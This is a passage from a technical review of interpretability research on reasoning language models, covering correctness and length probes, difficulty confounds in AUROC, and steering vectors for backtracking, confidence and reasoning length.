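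They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in AIME traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the second condition they also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have caught the errors. The text after the boundary also does have some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

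Finding the boundary this way takes a forward pass per sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a small attention probe to predict the three stages from the activations at the ends of the latest few sentences. On held-out MATH problems, it detected the boundary exactly or shortly afterwards in 92% of gpt-oss-20b traces and 98% of Qwen3-14B traces, but only 62% of Gemma's. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the first predicted final guess kept 89% of full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The same probe worked on logic puzzles without retraining, but stopping early lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

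These probes can't predict when a model will stop writing, because it may continue for thousands of tokens after committing to an answer.

### Difficulty as a confound

Some probes predict whether the model will solve the problem at all. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B write one trace for each of 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. This suggests, but does not establish, that the model represents its chance of success almost from the start.

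A probe can get a high AUROC by recognising which problems are hard. For example, suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first problem the same high score, and every attempt at the second the same low score, can't tell correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Yet of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, it ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and ties on 18. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90.

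Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general case as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem (0.18 in the example). With one trace per problem, as in David's experiment, $\lambda$ is zero, and the score can't show whether the probe has any information about the attempt itself.

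On 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces, Bulut found that a predictor using only the success of other attempts at the same problem reached 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt David's probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a public collection with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Pooled over problems, the four-token probe scored 0.849, very close to the original. Within the 22 problems that had enough failures to test, it scored 0.496, which is chance, and it stayed at chance at every position up to 512 tokens. A probe trained specifically to separate attempts at the same problem did slightly better, scoring 0.556 after 32 tokens, but the signal came mostly from three problems where failures were rare. In two of these, the failing attempts were also much shorter.

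*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared error scores for wrong and correct traces of the same problem. Wrong traces scored clearly higher in three of four ordinary language models. In the one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct traces scored slightly higher, though the comparison covered only 14 problems. That model's AUROC was 0.852 when traces were pooled across problems.

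Bulut's result concerns the first few hundred tokens. Probes at intermediate answers have more information to use, since a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Bulut predicts that a difficulty control would lower these probes' scores too. Zhang and colleagues didn't report one, so we don't know how much it would lower their score of 0.84 on MATH.

### What the text already gives away

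An activation is a deterministic function of the text up to that token, so in principle it can't contain information that the text lacks. In practice, a probe's value depends on how much it adds to a simple classifier that uses the same text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a correctness probe on Qwen3 models with a classifier that used eleven features of the trace, such as how often the reasoning backtracks and where the final answer appears. The probe scored 0.81 on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful difference.

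They also looked for where failed traces went wrong, by sampling continuations from many points to find the step after which the model almost never recovered. This step usually came late, at a median of 70–75% of the way through, so a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace does fairly well. No single probe beat that rule. At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained to find the step did no better than the rule in any of the ten runs. A better-built probe might succeed, because the labels came from as few as four continuations per point and the software read some activations from slightly too early in the trace.

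The gap between probe and text tends to be larger when the text baseline is weaker. Yuan and colleagues got 0.79 from activations after the first reasoning step and 0.59 from word frequencies in the same step, and concluded that the model conceals its errors. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a case where word frequencies were enough. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe picked the right one in 71% of 237 pairs, and a word-frequency baseline on the same 48 tokens did so in 76%. In most pairs, the correct answer stated its result later than the wrong one did.

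The best evidence that activations add information beyond the text comes from *Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They started from a relative of the logit lens that scores how strongly an activation supports words the model could *later* produce. Without using correctness labels, they merged these word directions into 64 axes with names such as "caution", "arithmetic" and "constraint", and averaged each axis over the whole trace. Their text baseline counted how often each of 3,000 tokens appeared. When they compared only attempts at the same problem, adding the 64 averages to the token counts raised AUROC by 0.135, 0.129 and 0.096 at gpt-oss-20b's low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.827.

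This controls for difficulty and vocabulary, which few studies do, but word counts ignore word order. On gpt-oss-120b, the 64 axes alone easily beat the word counts, but combining the two added nothing, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the 3,000 text features dominating the fit. They also counted unfinished runs as failures. At high effort, 41% of the smaller model's runs hit the length limit, and among finished answers alone, the gain in that setting was no longer distinguishable from zero. The readout is therefore probably detecting, in part, runs that are not progressing toward an answer.

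### Pooling scores over thousands of tokens

A per-token probe returns thousands of scores for one trace, and the way a researcher combines them affects both what the probe can detect and how much the result depends on trace length and problem difficulty. Averaging is stable but dilutes brief signals, far more over a whole trace than over one sentence. In a trace of 4,208 tokens, 20 tokens get less than 0.5% of the weight. Taking the maximum preserves brief signals, but a single false alarm can determine the result. If the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand per token and errors are independent, a trace of that length has a 98.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Longer traces also have higher maxima, and hard problems produce longer traces, so a maximum can look like a correctness signal when it mostly reflects length.

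Direct comparisons are scarce. Yuan and colleagues compared five options on 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model whose traces are short, and got 0.827 for the mean over steps, 0.800 for the maximum, 0.800 for the last token, 0.787 for the first step and 0.754 for the last step. The confidence interval for the maximum runs from 0.696 to 0.883, which includes all five scores, so the results don't establish which option is best.

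The target is a better guide. Correctness of an intermediate answer has a natural place to read it, the end of the chunk that contains the answer. The final choice has no such place, and learned attention over the prefix clearly helped there. For decisions during generation, a single high score is too noisy, which is why Scalena and colleagues required several in a row. Chen and colleagues accumulate evidence instead. Every 256 tokens they compute a failure score $s_t$, subtract its typical value $\kappa$, and keep a running total that can't fall below zero:

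$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - \kappa).$$

When the total crosses a limit, the controller abandons the attempt and starts another. On gpt-oss-20b at high effort, this raised accuracy from 56.8% to 62.2% and used about 1.4 times as many tokens. Accuracy was 57.8% in a control that swapped the scores between attempts at the same problem. The swap preserves all information about the problem's difficulty but removes information about the individual attempt.

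### From decodable to used

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the saved tokens that their models encode correctness but fail to use it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers and so adds outside information to the exit rule. The main rewards in DeepSeek-R1's training, for accuracy and format, also did little to encourage stopping once the model was confident. A probe's results also depend on how it was built. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations with different labels and designs, and the probes ranked the same kinds of failure in opposite orders.

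To find out whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change it. Yuan and colleagues did this on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, which are not reasoning models. They took the probe's error direction $\hat{w}$ and removed some of it during generation:

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. The researchers also blended activations from correct traces into new attempts. When they blended the two in equal proportions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They describe the signal as "diagnostic, not causal".

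The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Pasting in activations from another trace can ruin the output whatever those activations represent, so the collapse is weak evidence about the error direction. In one test that subtracted the direction on the 7B model, accuracy rose from 33% to 47%, but these percentages look like 5 and 7 correct out of 15, which would be a difference of two problems. More importantly, accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. A model could use a correctness signal to decide whether to check its work, even if the signal doesn't contain the information needed to fix a mistake. Changing the signal might then affect checking without improving accuracy.

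*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring two outcomes after each intervention on arithmetic puzzles: whether the puzzle can still be solved after the next step, and whether the completed answer is correct. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a confidence direction affects backtracking. The researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer and extracted a direction from the ratings. Directions from five datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with one another. The researchers then steered along this direction and measured the probability that the next token begins a backtrack. This is an appropriate test for a link between confidence and checking, which attribution graphs of the word "Wait", covered later, have not yet shown.

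Other directions do seem to control how a model treats its own reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) derived a direction from whether a model relies on a given step. Steering against this direction reduced the model's attention to a step that had been tampered with, and the model largely ignored that step. A direction learned on one set of competition problems also worked on other datasets.

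Chen and colleagues intervened on one of their named states, "case-splitting", which is common in runs that never finish. The model, gpt-oss-20b, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They raised the router's scores for experts that push activations towards case-splitting. Accuracy fell from 38% to zero, and 98% of runs hit the length limit. An equally strong edit to unrelated experts reduced accuracy just as much, so the drop in accuracy alone is not evidence about case-splitting. However, only the targeted edit made the model list case after case. One run with that edit contained 100 "Case" headings, while 160 control runs contained none.

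## Steering vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

Much of the steering work on reasoning models concerns backtracking, in which a model abandons or re-examines a line of reasoning, often after writing "Wait". A vector can make a model write "Wait" more often without making it backtrack, and backtracking doesn't always improve the answer. Most experiments measure only one of these three effects.

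### From labelled passages to a vector

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and settled on six labels: initializing (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. On 100 tasks, distilled reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for similar ordinary models. The reasoning models spent a larger share of those sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and a smaller share on recalling facts. Initializing and deduction had similar shares in both groups, so the researchers didn't try to steer them.

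To make the vectors, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic and lateral thinking. Three distilled models answered the tasks in responses of up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4o split the responses into passages labelled by behaviour. For each passage, the researchers averaged the activations over its tokens and the token just before it, up to ten tokens in all. They included the preceding token because its activation produces the passage's first word. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for the whole dataset from the mean for each behaviour, then rescaled the result to the length of a typical activation.

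This gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, the researchers used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, which estimates how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the next-token probabilities. The estimated effect peaked in the middle layers. It was also high in the first layers of the Llama model, but the researchers excluded those layers because the vectors there closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of 32 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 17 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 29 of 48 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

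They then steered the models on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of text with its label, and subtracting it reduced that share. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the adding-knowledge vector, it first listed the four suits, the number of cards in each and the formula for combinations.

This is good evidence that the directions affect what kind of text a model writes, but weaker evidence that each behaviour has its own mechanism. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking have a moderate positive cosine similarity, and the boundaries between the labels are unclear. In a riddle whose answer is a map, "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly" is labelled as example testing, although the model is rejecting an idea. GPT-4o also labelled the text used both to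 make the vectors and to judge their effect, so a systematic labelling error would affect both steps. The experiment measured the amount of each behaviour, not the accuracy of the answers.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in a distilled model's base model. They studied one pair, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. They then ran the same traces through both models and computed a difference-of-means vector from each model.

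They also varied the token positions from which they took activations. The strongest vectors came from layer 10 activations, taken 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence. That window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, so the vector can't simply encode the word "Wait", which the model has not yet written.

The base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas the cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. This comparison makes the similarity seem more striking than it is, because both vectors come from the same tokens and the distilled model began with the base model's weights, so many directions would be expected to survive fine-tuning.

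Steering the distilled model with either vector made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base-derived vector worked about as well as the other. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the distilled model to act on it.

The backtracking vector had a far larger effect than any of five controls: the mean activation, random Gaussian noise, a scaled-up copy of the activation itself, and vectors for deduction and for initializing. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait" somewhat, and the text remained coherent. So part of the effect of any steering vector may come from disturbing the model, and a backtracking experiment without a noise control is hard to interpret.

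The base-derived vector from layer 10 must work through the computation in later layers rather than by directly promoting the word "Wait". Under the logit lens, it gives no high score to words containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do promote these words, but they are less effective for steering.

The same direction, however, is a poor detector of backtracking. It is present on tokens throughout a trace, including many unrelated to backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. Adding the direction can cause backtracking, but without steering, something else must normally help trigger it. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such directions act together, which would explain why their vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They don't know what the vector represents. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues report inconclusive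 results from testing whether it represents something like uncertainty.

### Confidence and commitment

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* starts with the confidence direction described earlier. For comparison, it also derives a commitment direction from the behaviour itself, by subtracting the average activation at a trace's earlier proposed answers from the average at its final one. A backtracking word followed at least half of the earlier proposals and about 2% or fewer of the final ones.

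The two directions had almost the same effect on the probability that the next word was a backtracking word. In Qwen 3 32B, this probability differed by 0.645 between negative and positive steering along the confidence direction, and by 0.641 along the commitment direction. But the confidence direction moved the model's confidence rating by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 9, while the commitment direction moved it by 1.2. Across the three 32-billion-parameter models, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.03.

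Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore control the same word, so successfully steering "Wait" with a direction doesn't show what that direction represents. In Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the logit lens links the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, and the commitment direction to "However", "But" and the tag that closes the reasoning. This hints that the commitment direction acts mostly on the choice of word, while the confidence direction acts on something earlier.

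These results support the idea that backtracking has several triggers, and make confidence a plausible one. They don't establish that Ward's direction represents confidence, since the models and methods differ, and they don't show how much an unsteered model relies on confidence. In Olmo and Qwen 3, the strength of the confidence direction at a proposed answer correlated with whether the model stopped there (0.49 and 0.64). In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the correlation was zero, although the direction was still related to the probability of a backtracking word. The researchers also note that models sometimes stop without being confident, and write that they have spent long enough on the problem.

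### Behaviours that do not recur

A behaviour labelled in one sampled trace may not recur when the model is sampled again from the same point. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used keywords to find 541 paragraphs in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that seemed to reflect on earlier work or switch approach, then cut the trace at each of these points and sampled ten continuations. At 54% of the points, none of the continuations showed the behaviour. On average it recurred in 16.7% of continuations, and only 36 of the 541 points had a recurrence rate of at least 80%.

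Zhuang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this could spoil a steering vector. Suppose that a direction $\delta$ represents the behaviour, and that the activation at point $b$ contains it with probability $p_b$. If everything else cancels out, the average difference between reflective and ordinary paragraphs is

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx \bar{p}\,\delta = 0.167\,\delta.$$

The signal shrinks to a sixth of its full size while the noise stays the same. Keeping only the 36 stable points raises $\bar{p}$ to about 0.9, which makes the signal 5.4 times as strong. To test this, the researchers steered the model away from reflection on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 49.6% with the filtered vector and 42.6% with a vector from all 541 points. Vectors from 36 randomly chosen points averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from choosing stable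 points.

The filter is useful, but Zhuang and colleagues go too far in treating the unstable points as coincidental keyword matches. If a model would backtrack at a given point 30% of the time, and does so in this trace, the backtracking is real. They also take activations from the first token of the paragraph, which may itself be "Wait", so the model may already have started backtracking. The argument about dilution applies better to vectors like Ward's, which come from tokens before the backtracking. Activations there can reflect only a tendency to backtrack, and averaging over strong and weak tendencies would dilute the vector.

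Labels can also reflect unrelated content. Zhuang and colleagues removed directions that varied with the subject of the question, which added only 0.8 percentage points to the filtered vector's accuracy. In *Reflection Steering* (2026), the raw reflection direction partly overlaps with a direction for general reasoning, so removing it could also damage useful reasoning. The method therefore first makes the reflection direction perpendicular to the general one, which removes this measured source of overlap but may leave others.

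### Building a reasoning model from a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues argue more broadly that base models already have the mechanisms for reasoning, and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when to apply steering vectors to the base model.

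The vectors correspond to categories that the researchers derived from activations instead of choosing by hand. They collected 430,122 sentences from traces on 12,102 exam questions and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these averages, with only 5 to 50 features and at most three active per sentence, which is small enough for an autoencoder to work as a clustering method. A language model named each cluster based on up to 200 of its sentences. Scores for the consistency, completeness and distinctness of the categories levelled off at 10 to 20 categories, although the researchers used as few as five for some models. One cluster from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, "Verifying Intermediate Steps", contains the sentence "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

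A person who named 15 of the clusters without seeing the model's labels agreed fully with the model on eight and partly on six. The researchers also retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, and 93% of its features had a counterpart in the other runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This check may be too easy to pass, because the paper also reports that features within the same autoencoder typically had similarities close to 1, so even features from different categories could count as counterparts.

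The hybrid's results changed greatly between the 2025 version of the paper and the 2026 revision. The 2025 version reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models while steering about 12% of tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 63.4%, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 83.4%. The share of the gap recovered was

$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}} = \frac{63.4 - 37.8}{83.4 - 37.8} = 56.1\%.$$

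That result depended on a search over ten steering strengths and five choices of which tokens to steer. With a narrower search, the same hybrid reached 54.6%, closing 36.8% of the gap, and scored below the base model on MATH-500 (22.4% against 27.8%).

Several of the Qwen results from 2025 are weak evidence either way, because there was little or no gap between the original and distilled models to recover. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% and its distilled version 94.2%. If the test had 500 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, one question accounted for 6% of that gap. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 83.8%, three points higher than its distilled version.

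For the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues rebuilt the method and added four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models. At every position, the new hybrid compares the most likely next tokens from the base model and the reasoning model. If they match, it outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder selects a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream at a strength set by a small network. The researchers trained the vectors and this network together so that the steered base model would predict the reasoning model's token.

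The table gives the percentage accuracy of the base model, hybrid and reasoning model for five of the nine pairs, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 (−3%) | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 (1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 (32%) | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 (15%) |
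| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 (29%) | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 (14%) |
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 (71%) | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 (83%) |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement learning | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 (94%) | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 (60%) |

The gain for the Llama pair has disappeared. Across the four distilled models and QwQ-32B, the highest recovery on any of three tests is now 32%, and the average is 11%, compared with an average of 76% for the four ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues therefore now make the narrower claim that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

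The Llama result agrees with Ward's experiment on the same two models, in which the base model had a direction related to backtracking but didn't backtrack when the researchers added it. "Know how to reason" is therefore too strong for this pair. In a survey published before the revision, Hu and colleagues conclude that base models inherently have these abilities and that models trained by reinforcement learning learn when to activate them. The new figures only partly support this conclusion, and only for models trained purely by reinforcement learning.

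Small gaps raise even the 76% average. On a third test, ORZ-0.5B recovered 107% of a gap of less than ten points. The 7B and 32B ORZ models, which improved much more over their base models, recovered only about half of the gap on that test and 50–60% on MATH-500.

A simpler explanation for the contrast between the two kinds of training may be that they changed the base models by different amounts. The hybrids steered 5–12% of tokens for the ORZ models and 12–29% for the others. Since the hybrids steer only where the base and reasoning models disagree, the ORZ models seem to have stayed closer to their base models. A dozen or so vectors might be enough to cover a small change but not a large one, even if the large one involves no new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could reflect limits of their vectors.

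The intact hybrids for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B recovered about 77% of the gap. Randomizing one component at a time showed that the directions, the categories and the timing all contribute. Choosing a random category at each position cut recovery to 20–28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions cut recovery to −8% for ORZ-1.5B and 28% for ORZ-32B. The hybrids' success therefore doesn't come just from disturbing the base model.

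However, the method still depends heavily on the reasoning model, which runs alongside the base model at every token. Its disagreements with the base model determine where to steer, its activations determine the category, and its tokens were the training target for the vectors. That makes it hard to say how much of the recovered accuracy the base model could have produced by itself.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separate the timing from the content more directly. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was correct on 10.0% of attempts and the trained model on 19.3%. When they generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed, at about 4% of positions, accuracy reached 18.4%. Much of that gain came from the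 first word. Every response generated this way began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other substitutions, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

They then kept this opening and the same rule for finding disagreements, but used the base model's most likely token at each one instead of sampling. Accuracy was 14.7%. Identifying where the trained model would differ added 1.5 points, and using the token it would write added another 3.7, so the location of the important decisions contributed much less to accuracy than their content. This doesn't refute the claim that reinforcement learning teaches timing, because a single token is not a reasoning mechanism.

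### Words, changes of course and correct answers

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the strongest setting in this comparison. Steering may therefore increase the use of the word more than it increases backtracking. However, the researchers themselves judged about 83% of the keyword sentences to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled such sentences as uncertainty instead.

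The confidence experiments also show that an intervention's effect on backtracking words can differ from its effect on behaviour. At points where Qwen 3 32B was about to backtrack, the researchers either steered one token towards confidence or appended a sentence expressing confidence in the answer. Steering lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 70%, compared with 14% for the sentence. But the sentence raised the rate at which the model closed its reasoning within 128 tokens by 27%, compared with 16% for steering.

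Actual backtracking often makes no difference to the answer either. The models in that study proposed an answer six to ten times per trace on average, but in 84–89% of traces every proposed answer was the same. When the researchers steered gently towards confidence from the first token, the traces became shorter (the next section covers directions for length), and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Accuracy fell further on some hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because early confidence suppresses checks the model needs.

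Zhuang and colleagues report a large gain in accuracy from steering a model to reflect less. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, their final vector raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4% and cut the number of reflection keywords from 39 to 11 per response. Most of this gain probably comes from more responses finishing within the limit. Without steering, the same model scored 18.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so many of its failures under a tight limit must be unfinished answers. A fair test of whether reflection helps would let every trace run to its end.

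Forcing a model to write "Wait" can greatly reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a section heading right after a formula, where the trained model often paused. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In another test, they inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response. Both tests applied fixed rules to a base model, and a better rule for when to insert "Wait" might reduce accuracy less.

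Zhang and colleagues also examined the changes that the trained model's substitutions made on 19 problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. In the 38 successful responses, opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6% of the changes. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, which vectors for backtracking or uncertainty are not designed to reproduce.

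## Directions that set how long a model reasons

Steering a model away from backtracking tends to shorten its traces as a side effect. Other researchers have looked for a direction that controls length itself. A length direction is also a difference of means, but it compares long traces with short ones, or hard problems with easy ones, instead of comparing kinds of sentence. Du, Zhao and colleagues showed in *S3-CoT* (2026) that the two groups can also be the same problems, with an added instruction to reason at length in one group and briefly in the other.

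Some methods for shortening traces fall between the two types. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes one called SEAL, which takes the average activation after ordinary steps and subtracts the average after steps that reflect or change approach. SEAL is meant to save tokens, but its vector is essentially a backtracking vector with the sign reversed.

### Length before the first word of reasoning

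Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations predict the length of a reasoning trace before it begins. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the tag that opens the reasoning. On held-out MATH problems, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in distilled models and QwQ-32B, and predictions from deeper layers were more accurate.

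The result supports a weaker claim than Sheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models plan how long to reason. The activation at the opening tag is the same for every trace sampled from a problem, so the regression can't explain why one attempt takes 2,000 tokens and another 6,000. Like the early probes for success, it may only be measuring the problem's difficulty.

Their steering vectors have the same ambiguity, because they come from MATH's difficulty levels. For each level $i$ from 2 to 5, the vector is

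$$r_i = \text{mean}_{\text{level } i}(h) - \text{mean}_{\text{level } 1}(h).$$

The four vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99 in the layer where they aligned best, and they grew longer with difficulty. Some alignment is automatic because each vector is a difference from the same level 1 average. If the five averages differed only by random noise of equal size, the similarity would be about 0.5. The measured similarity is far higher, so difficulty does seem to move the activations along a single line.

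The researchers averaged the four vectors and added a multiple $\lambda$ of the result at every layer and token. Negative values shortened the reasoning and positive values usually lengthened it, while the final answer after the reasoning stayed about as long as before. On GPQA-Diamond, the results were as follows, with the number of reasoning tokens first and percentage accuracy second:

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
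|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 / 5.7 | 5,251 / 22.3 | 6,998 / 33.9 | 7,876 / 40.2 | 8,380 / 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 / 15.4 | 3,910 / 23.2 | 6,366 / 50.8 | 5,927 / 51.6 | 5,137 / 50.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 / 17.4 | 1,613 / 19.1 | 5,881 / 55.8 | 6,810 / 59.8 | 7,274 / 54.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 / 48.4 | 7,368 / 59.4 | 8,088 / 60.6 | 8,763 / 60.2 | 9,863 / 55.9 |

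At the strongest negative setting, all three distilled models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that steering damaged their output as well as shortening it. Contrary to the general pattern, adding the vector made the 14B model's traces shorter.

A small positive $\lambda$ raised average accuracy on mathematics in all five models, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

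The vector seems to affect reasoning length largely through the tag that closes the reasoning. Steering towards shorter traces raised this tag's logit, and steering towards longer ones lowered it. The reported changes in the logit of "Wait" were smaller than one ten-millionth, too small to support the researchers' view that the vector also encourages reflection.

Changing the tag's logit directly worked badly. When Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by 0.8, the models almost never finished and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When they doubled it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only 1,013 reasoning tokens but 5,795 answer tokens, probably because it kept reasoning in the answer. They take this as evidence that the vector changes something before the choice of tag. They may be right, but adding a constant to the logit would have been a fairer comparison than multiplying it, because doubling a negative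 logit makes the tag less likely.

### ThinkEdit and overly short reasoning

Shortening traces is not always the goal. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that distilled models did unusually badly on their shortest traces, even though one would expect short traces to go with easy problems. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy was about 20% lower for these traces.

One study collected reasoning traces for 1,000 GSM8K problems and compared activations from traces over 1,000 tokens with activations from traces under 100, averaging over each whole trace. From this comparison it computed two directions at every layer, one from the residual stream just after attention and one from just after the MLP. These directions may partly encode position, since most tokens in a 1,000-token trace come later than any token in a 100-token one.

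Sun and colleagues added each kind of direction at all layers, with multipliers from −0.08 to 0.08. Both kinds controlled reasoning length, and steering one layer at a time had the largest effect in the middle layers. Shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models they tested. Longer reasoning had a less consistent effect. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B by about ten points and lowered that of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by about the same amount. On the hardest MATH problems, it had no clear benefit.

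ThinkEdit itself changes the model's weights. For each attention head, the researchers measured how far its average output on short traces pointed towards short reasoning. They selected the top 2% of heads, most of them in the middle layers, and removed the direction from what those heads can write. With $\hat v$ as the length direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$W_O \leftarrow (I - \hat v \hat v^{\top})\, W_O.$$

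The edit changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Averaged over three models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.43 points, or by 1.3 points without a single result in which the 1.5B model went from 68.5% to 86.2% on elementary mathematics questions. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format on these questions, which means much of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. The gains on GSM8K, of 2.7 to 6.7 points, are more convincing.

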